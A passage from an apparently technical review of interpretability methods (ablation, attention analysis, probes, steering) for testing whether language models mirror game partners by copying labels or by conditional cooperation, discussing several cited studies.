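| No ablation | 90% | 20% | 70 | 96% |
| Random heads removed | 88% | 24% | 64 | 95% |
| Induction heads removed, rules intact | 52% | 47% | 5 | 94% |
| Induction heads removed, rules lost | 52% | 47% | 5 | 51% |

Removing the induction heads lowers the mirroring score by 65 points, compared with 6 points for removing random heads, so 59 points of the drop are specific to the induction heads.

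If the model still answers the rule questions correctly, this is good evidence that the heads are necessary for most of the mirroring with this prompt. It is weaker evidence for copying, because a conditional cooperator also needs to know what its partner did and might use the same heads to find out. The researcher could ask the model whether its partner's last move helped or hurt it. If the model answers correctly but no longer mirrors its partner, it still has the information that conditional cooperation requires, so copying is the more likely explanation. If it can't answer, both explanations remain open.

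If accuracy on the rule questions falls to 51%, the same mirroring score is very weak evidence about why the model mirrored. The model no longer seems able to identify which game it is playing, and in that state it would stop mirroring whether it had been copying or cooperating conditionally. The next step is to remove fewer heads until accuracy recovers, then check whether the mirroring score is still low.

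A score of 5 can also understate how much of the effect survives. Suppose the model cooperates 8% of the time after J and 3% after F. The difference is again 5 points, but here the model has shifted towards defecting in general. In log-odds, the difference between J and F was 3.58 before the ablation and is 1.03 after it, which is 29% of the original. With cooperation rates of 52% and 47%, it is only 0.20, or about 6%.

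Finally, the mirroring score might barely change, say from 70 to 62. The researcher then has to check that the ablation stopped the model from copying before concluding that it doesn't mirror by copying. One test is to have it continue a repeated sequence of random tokens. If it still can, other heads have probably taken over the copying and need to be ablated too. If it can't, but it still mirrors its partner and can still state the rules, induction heads are unlikely to be the main cause of the mirroring.

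## Attention to the partner's moves and an experiment that tested it

Some heads may copy the partner's latest move even though their induction scores are low. Researchers can find these heads by measuring how strongly each one attends to the partner's labels when the model chooses its move. In *What Suppresses Nash Equilibrium Play in Large Language Models?*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) removed the five heads in Llama 3 8B that attended most to the partner's past moves. This is the closest published experiment to the ablation test for mirroring, but the model they examined didn't mirror its partner.

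### Measuring attention to the partner's labels

If the last token of the prompt is at position n and the partner's labels are at positions p₁ to pₖ, then

partner attention = a(n, p₁) + a(n, p₂) + … + a(n, pₖ)

where a(n, j) is the head's attention weight on position j. The same sum over the model's own labels gives a comparison. Here are invented weights for one head and a three-round record:

| Round | Attention to the model's label | Attention to the partner's label |
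|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Total | 0.10 | 0.60 |

This head attends mainly to the partner's latest move. If attention were spread evenly over a 150-token prompt, the partner's three labels would get only 2% of it, so almost any head that responds to labels would exceed that. Attention to the model's own labels is a stricter baseline.

Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, measured attention to chosen words in this way to find out why Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct often uses a word that its prompt forbids. Rana located each word by its character position and converted the selected tokens back into text to check the selection. This check would be useful in a game too, because a label such as "Defect" can consist of more than one token.

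Rana averaged the weights over all heads in a layer, which could hide a single important head. In a layer of 32 heads, the head in the table would raise the average by only 0.019. For a game, it's better to report each head separately.

Low attention to the labels doesn't show that the model ignores its partner's moves. A head in an early layer may have copied the partner's label to the full stop after it, or to the start of the next line. A later head can then read the move from there without attending to the label.

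### Why high attention fits both explanations

Both copying and conditional cooperation need attention heads to carry the partner's move forward, so we would expect high partner attention from either.

The head may not even read the same information in the two cases. Game prompts usually state the payoffs before the record, so by the middle layers the vector at the partner's D can encode that the partner defected and that the model earned nothing. A head that attends to this position could read the letter D, the fact of the defection, or both, and its attention weights would look the same whichever it read.

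Rana's results show that attention can reveal little about what a model will do. The study compared prompts where the model obeyed a ban on a word with prompts where it used the word anyway. Among prompts where the word was at least 80% likely without the ban, the word received 1.2% of the attention when the model obeyed and 1.1% when it didn't. The components' outputs differed more, with the last layer's MLP raising the banned word's logit by 12.4 when the model used the word and 9.7 when it obeyed.

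Rana also tested whether failures can be identified by the model attending more to the forbidden word than to the words "Do not". The model did this in 90% of failures, but also in 93% of successes. A study of mirroring needs the same comparison. If a head attends strongly to the partner's last move when the model matches that move, the researcher should check whether the head attends just as strongly when the model doesn't match it.

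### The debate over attention as an explanation

Researchers have argued since 2019 about whether attention weights explain a model's output at all. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested text classifiers and question-answering systems, most of them built on recurrent networks, which process a text word by word. The weights correlated only weakly with other measures of how much each word affected the output. They could also often find very different weights that gave the same output. For one negative film review, most of the attention was on "waste", but the model gave the same probability that the review was negative when the researchers moved the attention to "was".

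Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the evidence on correlation but rejected the argument from alternative weights. A model learns its attention weights together with its other parameters, so substituting new weights for each text separately doesn't produce another model that actually uses those weights. They also argued that attention can be a valid explanation without being the only one.

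In one test, they gave the attention weights to a simpler model that processed each word without its neighbours. On hospital records of patients with and without diabetes, this model scored 0.753 out of 1 with the learned weights, 0.404 with equal weights, and 0.503 with misleading weights that they had trained to differ from the learned ones. The learned weights therefore carried information about which words mattered.

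Much of the disagreement is about what counts as an explanation. Wiegreffe and Pinter make a good case that attention weights aren't arbitrary, but their results don't show that a strongly attended word caused the output. To explain mirroring, we need to know its cause, and finding it requires changing something in the model.

In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) made all heads in language models with up to 3 billion parameters attend more to articles, prepositions and punctuation. At a distance of five tokens, attention to these tokens rose by 16% to 24%, but the predictions of GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B didn't improve. In a separate experiment, adding commas at clause boundaries improved predictions. Dangal and Shakya conclude that such tokens matter because of the information in their vectors rather than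 the amount of attention they receive.

This experiment is only loosely relevant to a game. The change affected every head at once, and the researchers didn't check whether attention had also risen at the longer distances where they found no effect. Increasing one head's attention to the partner's last label could still change the model's move.

### What a head's output adds

Position j adds a(n, j) × v(j) to a head's output, where v(j) is the vector at j after the head's learned transformation. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) therefore measured the length of this product instead of the attention weight a(n, j) alone. For example, a weight of 0.60 on a vector of length 0.1 contributes a vector of length 0.06, while a weight of only 0.10 on a vector of length 2 contributes one of length 0.20.

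Kobayashi and colleagues found many such cases in BERT, a language model from 2018. BERT's heads put large attention weights on the special tokens that separate passages, but the vectors they took from those tokens were short, so the tokens contributed little to the heads' output. Ranking positions by attention alone would have greatly overstated the importance of these tokens.

The length of a contribution doesn't tell us which label it favours. For a choice between J and F, a more useful measure is

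contribution of position j to the log-odds of F = a(n, j) × [v(j) · (u_F − u_J)]

Here u_F and u_J are the vectors that the model uses to compute the two labels' logits, and the dot means multiplying entry by entry and adding up. The formula leaves out a rescaling step before the final layer's output. Suppose three heads each put 0.60 of their attention on a partner's F:

| Value of v(j) · (u_F − u_J) | Contribution to the log-odds of F | Possible role of the head |
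|---|---|---|
| +1.5 | +0.9 | Promotes the partner's label |
| −1.0 | −0.6 | Suppresses the partner's label |
| 0 | 0 | Passes information to later layers, or does nothing |

In GPT-2 Small, McDougall and colleagues found a copy suppression head, which suppresses what it attends to.

Conditional cooperation also favours answering F with F, so even a positive contribution doesn't prove copying. If the payoffs made matching the partner a mistake, a head that only copies should still promote F.

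### The models and prompts of Lekeas and Stamatopoulos

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos had four models play 50-round matches: Llama 3 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5 with 32 and 72 billion. In the prisoner's dilemma, the payoffs were the usual 5, 3, 1 and 0 points. They prompted each model to maximise its own total and included the game's Nash equilibrium in the prompt. In this equilibrium both players defect, and neither can gain by changing its move alone.

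When prompted for a one-word answer, the 8B model cooperated in 2% of rounds against a copy of itself, while the three larger models cooperated in 100%.

To study the 8B model's internal activity, the researchers wrote artificial records of 5 to 24 rounds. In the prompts behind their main results, both players had defected in every round. At the end of each prompt, the researchers took the model's probabilities of "Cooperate" and "Defect" and rescaled them to add up to 1. The rescaled probability of "Cooperate", which they call the readout, averaged 0.393.

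The readout isn't quite the probability that the model would cooperate in a match. The prompts for these tests lacked the chat markers used in the matches and asked the model to think step by step before answering. When the researchers let the model continue such a prompt, it began with "Please respond with your answer" instead of a move. The two action words may therefore have received only a small share of the total probability.

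### The late rise towards cooperation

The researchers used a method called the logit lens to follow the readout through the network. It converts the residual stream after each layer into token probabilities, as if that layer were the last. For about three quarters of the 8B model's layers, the result leaned towards defecting. Cooperation then rose steeply before falling again at the end. Two of the larger models also showed a late rise:

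| Model | Highest late probability of cooperating | Final readout |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.952, layer 30 of 32 | 0.393 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.970, layer 77 of 80 | 0.821 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.970, layer 77 | 0.589 |

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos call this rise a cooperative override. In their view, the models lean towards the equilibrium move and then suppress it. The rise also appears in the version of Llama 3 8B that had not been trained to follow instructions, where it reached about 0.99 and did not fall again. Later training therefore seems to have restrained the tendency rather than created it.

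The researchers also argue that the three models rank in the same order by their final readouts as by their play when they reason first. The figures don't support this. The researchers measure play by its distance from equilibrium, which is 0 if both players always defect and 2 if both always cooperate. They report a distance of 0.00 for Llama 3 70B and describe this as full cooperation, but on their scale 0.00 means full defection.

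### Removing the heads that attend to the partner

The researchers then ablated the five heads in the 8B model that attended most to the partner's past moves:

| Change to the model | Change in the readout |
|---|---|
| Any one of the five heads removed | At most 0.072 |
| All five removed | 0.041 |
| A whole layer removed, as a control | 0.220 |
| One direction steered | About 0.6 |

The study included a whole-layer control to check that the ablation code worked. In an earlier version, a programming error left the model unchanged, so the seven published results were copies of the baseline. The corrected experiment also found small effects, but it measured them with the ablation working.

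Removing all five heads changed the readout less than removing just the most influential one. Some of the heads probably have opposite effects on it, or other components make up for the combined loss. In either case, the readout on these prompts doesn't depend much on the five heads.

This is weak evidence against copying. The five heads are about 0.5% of the model's 1,024, and the researchers chose them by what they attend to, not by whether they promote those labels. Other heads could copy the same move. The model also favoured the recorded move only slightly, with odds of about 1.5 to 1 for Defect, so there may have been little copying to remove.

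### Steering the decision

Steering means adding a fixed vector to the residual stream while the model runs. The researchers extracted a vector they associated with cooperation and added it in three layers, at different strengths. At a strength of −5, the readout fell to 0.005. At +15, it rose to 0.974, which is the change of about 0.6 in the table. But the model's text was already visibly worse at +10, and at ±20 it collapsed into repetition.

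A gentler method, clamping, left the text fluent. In one layer, the researchers set the amount of the vector at the last token to a fixed value and left other positions unchanged. Increasing this value from −30 to +30 raised the readout steadily from 0.000 to 0.925. They conclude that this direction controls the decision.

The researchers' own controls are reason for caution. When they clamped three random directions at the same two extremes, the readout went from 0.786 to 0.111 for one and from 0.858 to 0.038 for another. These changes had the opposite sign, but the sign of a random vector is arbitrary. Clamping an unrelated direction at large values can evidently change the decision a lot too. When the researchers extracted the vector again from new prompts, the result was nearly unrelated to the first and had much less effect when clamped.

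It's also doubtful that the vector represents cooperation in general. In the stag hunt, two players earn 4 points each if both hunt a stag, but a player who hunts a hare always earns 3. Steering towards "cooperation" made the model choose the hare more often, even though only hunting the stag relies on the partner.

An ablation removes what a few heads normally contribute, while researchers can make steering as strong as they like. The large steering effect therefore doesn't make the small ablation effect more meaningful.

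### When the labels lose their meaning

The wording had a larger effect on play than the ablation had on the readout. In a series of prompts, the researchers removed the statement about the equilibrium, replaced the game's name with a neutral one, rescaled the payoffs, and finally replaced Cooperate and Defect with Circle and Square. These are the average cooperation rates in matches between copies of the same model:

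| Prompt | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B | Qwen2.5 32B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Equilibrium not stated | 3% | 100% | 100% | 91% |
| Neutral name | 51% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Payoffs rescaled | 100% | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Circle and Square | 72% | 52% | 36% | 47% |

The larger models almost always cooperated when the word Cooperate appeared, but only about half the time or less without it. Neither copying nor conditional cooperation predicts this, since neither should depend on which words serve as labels. Some of the cooperation seems to be a response to the word itself.

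The 8B model's readout was much less sensitive to the wording of the prompt. It stayed between 0.359 and 0.393 in all four versions with the words Cooperate and Defect, while the model's cooperation rate in matches ranged from 2% to 100%. This may be partly because the artificial records always showed defection, while the record in a match depends on how the models have played. Still, an ablation could change play a lot without changing the readout.

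With the labels Circle and Square, the readout followed the record closely. The 8B model gave the move repeated in the record a probability of 0.85 to 0.93 in the disguised prisoner's dilemma and six randomly generated games. With the labels Cooperate and Defect, the repeated move was Defect, and its probability was only 0.61 to 0.64. The late rise towards cooperation was also absent with Circle and Square.

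This looks like copying, partly offset by the word Cooperate. The repeated moves were also equilibrium moves, so the model could have chosen them for their payoffs, but it showed little skill at finding equilibria on its own. Its play came close to an equilibrium in only 8% of 48 random games. In one of the six games used for the readout, it chose the cooperative move in 95% of rounds when playing against itself, but followed the equilibrium move when given an artificial record of it.

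However, both players' recorded moves were identical in these prompts, so copying either player's moves or following tit-for-tat would give the same answer. The 0.85 to 0.93 result is therefore good evidence that the model continues a uniform record, but it doesn't show whether the model is repeating its own moves or mirroring its partner's.

### Repetition in the matches

Some of the matches are more informative because the players' moves differed or because repeating them lowered the payoff. These examples come from runs in which each model always chose its most probable answer.

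In 12 of the random games, no fixed pair of moves is an equilibrium, so one player can always gain by switching. When the 8B model played against itself, it still settled on a fixed pair from the second round in five of these games. One copy then lost every remaining round and fell behind by as much as 391 points. The model would behave this way if it copied its own last move, but not if it reasoned about payoffs.

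Qwen2.5 32B came closer to mirroring in the battle of the sexes, where two players want to choose the same event but one prefers opera and the other football. Over 50 rounds, two copies of the model switched events every round and never chose the same one. Each therefore kept playing what its partner had just played, and neither earned a point. Copying the partner's last label would produce this pattern, but so would alternating by habit, or expecting the partner to repeat its last choice and trying to match it.

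Matching pennies provides a counterexample. One player wins if both choose the same side of a coin, and the other wins if they differ. When Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B each played against a copy of themselves, both players switched labels together after every round, so the same player won all 50 rounds. A mechanism that only favours the latest label can't produce this alternation, although a context-sensitive induction head could continue it once it had started.

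### Why the experiment doesn't settle the cause of mirroring

The ablation had no mirroring to remove, because the model it was applied to, Llama 3 8B, didn't mirror its partner in the first place. With the original prompt, the model defected almost all the time. The researchers also tested it on 50 artificial records in which the partner had always cooperated. It gave Defect a higher probability than Cooperate on every one, as it did on the 50 records of constant defection.

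The larger models are better candidates for mirroring. They cooperated with each other in every round, but their cooperation collapsed when they were paired with the 8B model. The distance from equilibrium fell from 2.00 to between 0.07 and 0.09. If the 8B model cooperated once in 50 rounds and its partner twice, the distance would be 0.063. A tit-for-tat player would also cooperate twice against a partner that cooperated only in the first round.

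A player that never forgives would do the same, because the 8B model hardly ever gave its partner a reason to cooperate again. After the first few rounds, both players also defected over and over, so repeating either player's last move gives the same answer. We can learn much only from the larger model's response to the first defection, and Lekeas and Stamatopoulos did not ablate any heads in the larger models.

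No study seems to have ablated induction heads in a model that mirrors its partner. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* uses ablation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but it removes sentences from the model's written reasoning rather than disabling attention heads.

Llama 3 70B would be a natural choice for the missing experiment, since its weights are public and it stops cooperating when its partner defects. A researcher could ablate its induction heads on records that end with the partner's first defection. But the word Cooperate itself affects how the model plays, and when the moves are labeled Circle and Square instead, the model no longer cooperates reliably even with a copy of itself. The researcher would first have to find neutral labels with which the model still mirrors its partner.

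## Looking for a representation of the partner and the payoffs

Prompt changes and ablations mainly test for copying, so they support conditional cooperation by ruling copying out. Researchers can also look for conditional cooperation directly. A model that cooperates because its partner does must estimate how the partner plays and relate that estimate to the payoffs, and the result must affect its move.

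Suppose both players have cooperated for ten rounds. Copying makes another Cooperate more likely. For a player that wants points, though, the best move depends on why the partner has cooperated. A partner that always cooperates won't retaliate against a defection, but a tit-for-tat partner will. If a researcher could change the model's estimate of its partner without changing the record, and the model's move changed as the payoffs imply, copying from the record couldn't explain the change.

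### What a probe can show

To look for such an estimate, researchers train a probe to predict a fact about the game from the model's internal vectors. The model itself stays unchanged. A linear probe for the probability that the partner plays A computes

P(A) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

where h is the vector from the residual stream, and w and b are the learned weights and constant. If h is (2, −1, 0.5), w is (0.8, 0.3, −0.4) and b is −0.2, the exponent's sum w · h + b is 0.9 and the probe's estimate is 71%. Real vectors have thousands of entries.

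A good score on new games shows that the vectors contain the information, but the probe may have learned part of the task itself, for example by memorising which words go with which answer. *Control tasks* test for this by giving words random labels, as *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) explains. If a probe learns the random labels equally well, its score on the real labels is little evidence about the model.

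A probe may also find information that the model never uses. Barez and colleagues give the example of information left over from earlier processing. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), probes recovered grammatical properties about equally well whether or not the model's task required them.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, measured how far the information a probe relies on can differ from the information that affects the model's answer. Their probe predicted whether Gemma 2 9B would answer True or False when instructed to lie. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks an internal vector into a few active "features" from a large dictionary, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. Only 22 of the 200 features most closely aligned with the probe were among the 200 to which the model's answer was most sensitive. Removing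 features that were on both lists changed 13% to 27% of answers, compared with 6% for features that only the probe relied on and 1% for random features.

The researchers chose the shared features for their influence on the answer, which partly explains the larger effect. The 6% is more informative because the features behind it shifted the probe's reading much more than the shared ones did.

Probes can also miss information that a model uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects and found that patching some middle-layer vectors changed the answer, although probes recovered little about the count from those vectors. Failing to find an estimate of the partner with probes is therefore weak evidence that the model has none.

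### Estimates of the partner in three models

Sobotka and colleagues trained linear probes on Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. In their main repeated games, the payoffs were random and the partner played A with a fixed probability, whatever the model did. The moves listed as the model's own also came from a random rule. After up to 30 rounds, the probe read the vector at the last token of the prompt, just before the model's move, and estimated the partner's probability of playing A.

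The researchers also asked the models to state this probability. The decoded estimates were closer to the truth than the stated ones, and the same was true of most other hidden facts they tested, such as another poker player's card. A model that wrongly describes its partner may still have the right information, so a wrong answer about the partner's last move in an ablation test doesn't prove that the ablation removed that information.

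The decoded estimate is much weaker evidence of a model of the partner than it first appears. Sobotka and colleagues trained a second linear predictor on the raw moves and payoffs, without the language model, and it did nearly as well. If the partner has played A in 14 of 20 rounds, counting gives an estimate of 70%. A mechanism that copies the most frequent label needs the same count. In Llama, the probe for this estimate worked best at layer 10 of 80, the earliest layer they tried, which fits a simple tally.

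Their result on payoffs is harder to explain by counting. The prompts described games where one player's gain is the other's loss, with no earlier rounds to copy. A probe could recover the equilibrium strategies well above chance, while the predictor trained on the raw payoffs could not. Computing these strategies requires division, which a linear rule can't do, so the models had evidently combined the payoffs in some way before choosing. They may not have computed the equilibrium, though, because a network transforms numbers in many ways and a probe might calculate it from the results. Running the same probe on an untrained network would help rule this out.

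The models did worse when the partner's behaviour depended on a condition. In one test, the prompt described two possible partners and the model had to work out which one it faced. Accuracy in the larger models was above 75% when each partner had one fixed strategy, but fell below 65% when each had one strategy for "blue" rounds and another for "red" ones. Tit-for-tat is also conditional, since it depends on the other player's last move. But none of the partners in these games reacted to the model, so the games didn't test whether the probes could detect reciprocity.

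In round 15, a probe learned to decode the partner's first and latest moves from Llama most easily, and the middle ones least easily. Copying heads that favour the first or latest match could use these moves. But tit-for-tat also needs the latest move, so this pattern fits both explanations.

### From the estimate to the move

Sobotka and colleagues tested whether the estimates affect play by using the probe's weights as a steering vector to push the models towards a different estimate of the partner's strategy. In about 70% of trials, compared with 50% expected by chance, the model's play moved closer to how it played when the partner really had that strategy.

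This is weak evidence of a causal path, and copying could produce the same result. If the probe reads a count of the labels, steering changes that count, and a model that copies the most frequent label will change its move. The comparison doesn't rule out copying, because a copier would also play differently against a real partner with another strategy. A better test would be whether the steered model moves towards the *best reply* to the new estimate, in games where the best reply differs from the label the partner is expected to play.

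The models often failed to choose the best reply. Llama earned only 34.4% of the available improvement over random play. Choosing the best reply to the decoded estimate would have gained 96.2% of the remaining improvement and raised the payoff in about 95% of games for all three models.

Part of this loss must come from failing to compare payoffs, not from ignoring the partner. When payoffs are independent random numbers, in half of the games one action is better whatever the partner does, so a player can choose correctly in those games without predicting its partner's move. These results make it less safe to assume that a sensible-looking move came from a payoff calculation, but they don't show that it came from copying instead.

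Llama's choices were also influenced by a preference for the letter A. When A was the best reply to the decoded estimate, Llama often gave it a probability above 90%, but it gave B much less when B was best. It still preferred A when the researchers listed B first. This preference favours A whatever the partner did, so it isn't copying, but it can distort the mirroring score. Suppose the partner's last label makes the matching answer four times as likely as the other. Without a letter preference, the model plays A 80% of the time after A and 20% after B, a difference of 60 points. If a preference then multiplies the odds of A by 9, the rates become 97% and 69%, a difference of only 28 points. Researchers should therefore also run every game with the labels swapped.

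Probing Llama layer by layer gave a more encouraging result. Information about which partner it faced became much easier to decode around layer 30, and its next action became easier to predict in layers 35 to 40. We would expect this order if the model used an estimate of its partner to choose its move, but the order alone doesn't prove that it did.

### A model that reasons before it moves

*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* looks for the same order in written reasoning. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B played 250 games of the prisoner's dilemma, 50 against each of five partners. One always cooperated, one always defected, one chose at random, one played tit-for-tat, and one, grim trigger, cooperated until the model first defected and then always defected. Each game lasted 30 rounds, but the prompt stated a 70% chance of another round and showed only the latest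 ten rounds.

The researchers cut off the model's reasoning after each sentence and asked it to identify the partner and choose a move. They tracked its predictions by reading the probabilities it gave to the possible answers, so they didn't need to train a probe.

| Partner | Identified before reasoning | Identified after | Probability of best move before | Probability of best move after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
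| Always cooperates | 1.7% | 87.8% | 27.1% | 83.3% |
| Always defects | 90.6% | 96.0% | 34.2% | 93.6% |
| Random | 0.0% | 26.1% | 32.0% | 86.8% |
| Grim trigger | 9.7% | 20.7% | 40.7% | 87.9% |
| Tit-for-tat | 49.3% | 51.4% | 71.3% | 35.2% |

For all five partners, changes in the model's estimate of the partner predicted later changes in its move better than changes in its move predicted later changes in the estimate. The estimate settled 29% of the way through the reasoning against a partner who always defected and 88% against tit-for-tat, while the move typically settled at 98%. This pattern would appear if the estimate influenced the move, but also if the model tended to discuss the partner first and the move last.

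The effect of the payoffs is clearer. Against a partner who always cooperates, a player who defects throughout can expect 5 ÷ 0.3 = 16.7 points, compared with 10 for cooperating throughout. In one game, the model cooperated for seven rounds and then defected from round 8 onwards, although its partner had not defected before then. Copying a move from the record can't explain the first defection, but it could help explain the later ones, because the record then included the model's own defections.

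Against tit-for-tat, cooperating throughout earns 10 points, while defecting throughout earns only 5 + 0.7 ÷ 0.3 = 7.3. Here reasoning seemed to make the model worse. In 94.6% of the rounds where it ended with the wrong idea of a tit-for-tat partner, the right answer had appeared earlier in the round. As mutual defections built up, the model increasingly mistook the partner for one who always defects. After ten rounds of mutual defection, nothing in the prompt distinguishes the two kinds of partner, so some of these errors were unavoidable.

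Converting the table into cooperation rates also changes how we interpret the fall from 71.3% to 35.2%. Before reasoning, the model cooperated with the first three partners at rates of 73%, 66% and 68%, although defecting is the best move against them. It cooperated with tit-for-tat at a similar rate, 71%, so its good score there reflected a general lean towards cooperation rather than recognition of the partner. After reasoning, the four rates were 17%, 6%, 13% and 35%.

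This model therefore hardly mirrored its partner. Its cooperation with the partner who always cooperated and the one who always defected differed by about 7 points before reasoning and 10 after. The study provides good evidence that a model can work with ideas about its partner's type, but little evidence about what causes mirroring in models that do mirror.

The researchers also translated the model's internal vectors into words it was likely to produce later. In one round against tit-for-tat, "exploit" appeared in this readout 605 tokens before the model wrote it. Words about punishment appeared in 70% of the reasoning segments about tit-for-tat partners and 56% of those about partners who always defected. But they were most common, at 74%, with random partners, who never punish. The researchers didn't remove these concepts to see whether the model's move changed.

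### When the answer comes from the reasoning

If a model reasons in writing before it answers and has just written "I should defect", its answer of Defect may simply copy that sentence. This copying would be harmless, but it would not explain why the model wrote the sentence. The researcher has to find out how the model reached that conclusion, including whether it did so by copying.

In *From Reasoning to Answer*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied how answers depend on reasoning in three DeepSeek models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. As the models wrote their answers to maths problems, the attention of certain middle-layer heads moved through the reasoning in step. Patching the activations at key reasoning tokens could reverse an answer. The ten heads that attended most to the reasoning overlapped very little with the ten strongest induction heads, so removing induction heads might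 leave this route from reasoning to answer intact.

Models also copy text while reasoning. *Improving Chain-of-Thought for Logical Reasoning via Attention-Aware Intervention* (2026) shows a head in Qwen3-8B attending to the phrase "Gary is round" as the model repeats it later in a logic problem. In the 14-billion-parameter model's games against less predictable partners, about half of the later reasoning consisted of going back over earlier steps and reciting the record. The model needs to copy labels accurately to do this, so removing its copying heads could ruin a real attempt at conditional cooperation. The resulting drop in mirroring would look like evidence for the copying explanation.

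A researcher could edit the reasoning instead. Suppose it says: "My partner defected last round. If I cooperate again, I may get nothing. I should defect." Three changes test different steps:

1. Replace the last sentence with "I should cooperate" and ask for the move. If the model now cooperates, its answer follows the written conclusion.
2. Replace the first sentence with "Last round left us with 3 points each", delete everything after it, and let the model continue. If it now decides to cooperate, its conclusion depends on what the partner did, and the edited sentence contains no label to copy.
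3. Keep only the original first sentence, but change the payoffs so that answering a defection with another is a mistake. If the model now decides to cooperate, its conclusion depends on the payoffs as well.

The second test also requires changing the record in the prompt, because the model may otherwise detect the contradiction and correct it. The third test requires several versions of the payoffs, because Han and colleagues found that rescaling alone can change how often models cooperate.

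In the published test on the 14-billion-parameter model, the researchers removed one sentence at a time, kept all the later text, and measured how much the model's next-token predictions shifted across that text. Removing sentences about the partner shifted these predictions. The test did not let the model write a new ending, which would show whether the removal also changes its move.

### Steering towards words and towards cooperation

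Steering can also start from a concept instead of a probe. Chojnacki (2025), in *Interpretable Risk Mitigation in LLM Agent Systems*, used features from sparse autoencoders in a prisoner's dilemma where "green" meant cooperate and "blue" meant defect. The three models chose a fourth move after each of the 64 possible records of three rounds. Chojnacki added or subtracted one feature at a time and measured the average probability of blue:

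| Feature | Model | Blue when added | Blue when subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Green" | Gemma 2B | 23% | 95% |
| "Blue" | Gemma 2B | 80% | 4% |
| Sacrifice | Gemma 2B | 22% | 69% |
| Trust | Gemma 2B | 50% | 47% |
| Environment | Gemma 2 2B | 34% | 84% |
| Environment | Llama 3 8B | 42% | 95% |

The colour features change the move because they make a particular word more likely. The sacrifice feature looks more like cooperation, but the size of its effect doesn't establish that. A feature for the environment, which has no obvious connection with the game, had a slightly larger effect in two models, and the trust feature had almost none.

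The study's main example is a feature for good or bad faith in Llama 3 8B. According to the text, adding it lowers defection from 75% to 47%, but the table of results gives the two figures the other way round. The text and table disagree in the same way on the smaller figures for trust, so it is unclear whether the good-faith feature promotes cooperation or defection.

Swapping the colours' meanings would test whether a feature represents a word or cooperation. When green means defect, a feature for the word "green" should still favour green, but a feature for cooperation should now favour blue. One reason to expect some features to fail this test is that the steering direction that *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* describes in Llama 3 8B stopped working when neutral labels replaced Cooperate and Defect.

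Even a feature that passes may have nothing to do with *conditional* cooperation. Chojnacki's averages measure how often a model cooperates overall, and a model that became more self-sacrificing might cooperate whatever its partner did, which would lower its mirroring score. The 64 records are well suited to checking this because the partner's last move is green in half and blue in the rest, with the same mix of earlier moves in each half. Comparing the two halves gives a mirroring score for each feature.

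In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) steered Qwen2.5-7B with vectors for whole character traits. To make a vector for altruism, they collected altruistic and selfish answers to the same moral dilemmas, then subtracted the model's average internal activity on the selfish answers from its average on the altruistic ones. Adding this vector raised the model's average gift from $15 to $55 out of a $100 budget and increased its cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

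The forgiveness vector had less consistent effects. As its strength increased, the steered model's answers became more forgiving, as rated by another language model, but its choices in several games became less forgiving. After a betrayal in a trust game, for example, it wrote about rebuilding confidence but sent only about $30. A test of mirroring therefore has to measure the model's moves, since a vector may make a model sound cooperative without making it cooperate.

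Sun and Zhang's vectors for expectations of others are the most relevant to conditional cooperation. They changed the model's predictions of another player's generosity more than the vectors for its own behaviour did, which suggests that the model represents others' behaviour and its own at least partly separately. However, Sun and Zhang used the expectation vectors only to change predictions. The next step would be to keep the record in the prompt the same, use the vectors to make the model predict cooperation, and see whether it cooperates more itself. If it does so only when the payoffs reward returning cooperation, that would be much better evidence for conditional cooperation than a probe can provide.

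### What remains possible without the weights

Outsiders can't use probes, steering, patching or ablation on closed models such as GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.6, but they can change the labels, the payoffs and the record. They can also ask the model for its estimate of the partner, calculate the best reply to that estimate, and compare it with the model's move. They should ask in a separate conversation, because an estimate stated during the game would add a label that the model could copy.

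Sobotka and colleagues made this comparison with GPT-5.4 mini. In games with two actions, playing the best reply to the model's own stated estimate would have raised its payoff in 8.5% of cases, far fewer than in the open models. With three actions, the share rose to 28.1%. GPT-5.4 mini also preferred the letter B to A, while GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reasoned before answering, had little or no letter preference.

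Closed models thus seem to use payoffs better in simple games, and researchers can test this using only the models' outputs. To study mirroring this way, they would need games in which the best reply differs from the partner's last label. A model that reliably chose the best reply in those games would not be copying that label. If it chose the label instead, researchers couldn't determine from its outputs whether it was using a copying head or a learned tit-for-tat rule.

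## Deciding what a copying circuit shows about cooperation

Tit-for-tat is a rule for copying a partner's last move, so copying heads may be how a model carries out conditional cooperation. Suppose that removing these heads ends the model's mirroring, although it can still state the rules and report what its partner did. That result would suggest that copying explains the mirroring, but it wouldn't be evidence against cooperation if the model cooperates by copying.

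### Tit-for-tat as a rule for copying

Game theorists often define cooperative strategies in terms of copying. Affonso used 13 fixed programs as partners in the cooperation games, including tit-for-tat, mirror and soft majority. Mirror copies the other player's last action, so it can differ from tit-for-tat only at the start. Soft majority cooperates if the other player has cooperated more than half the time, which amounts to copying that player's most frequent move.

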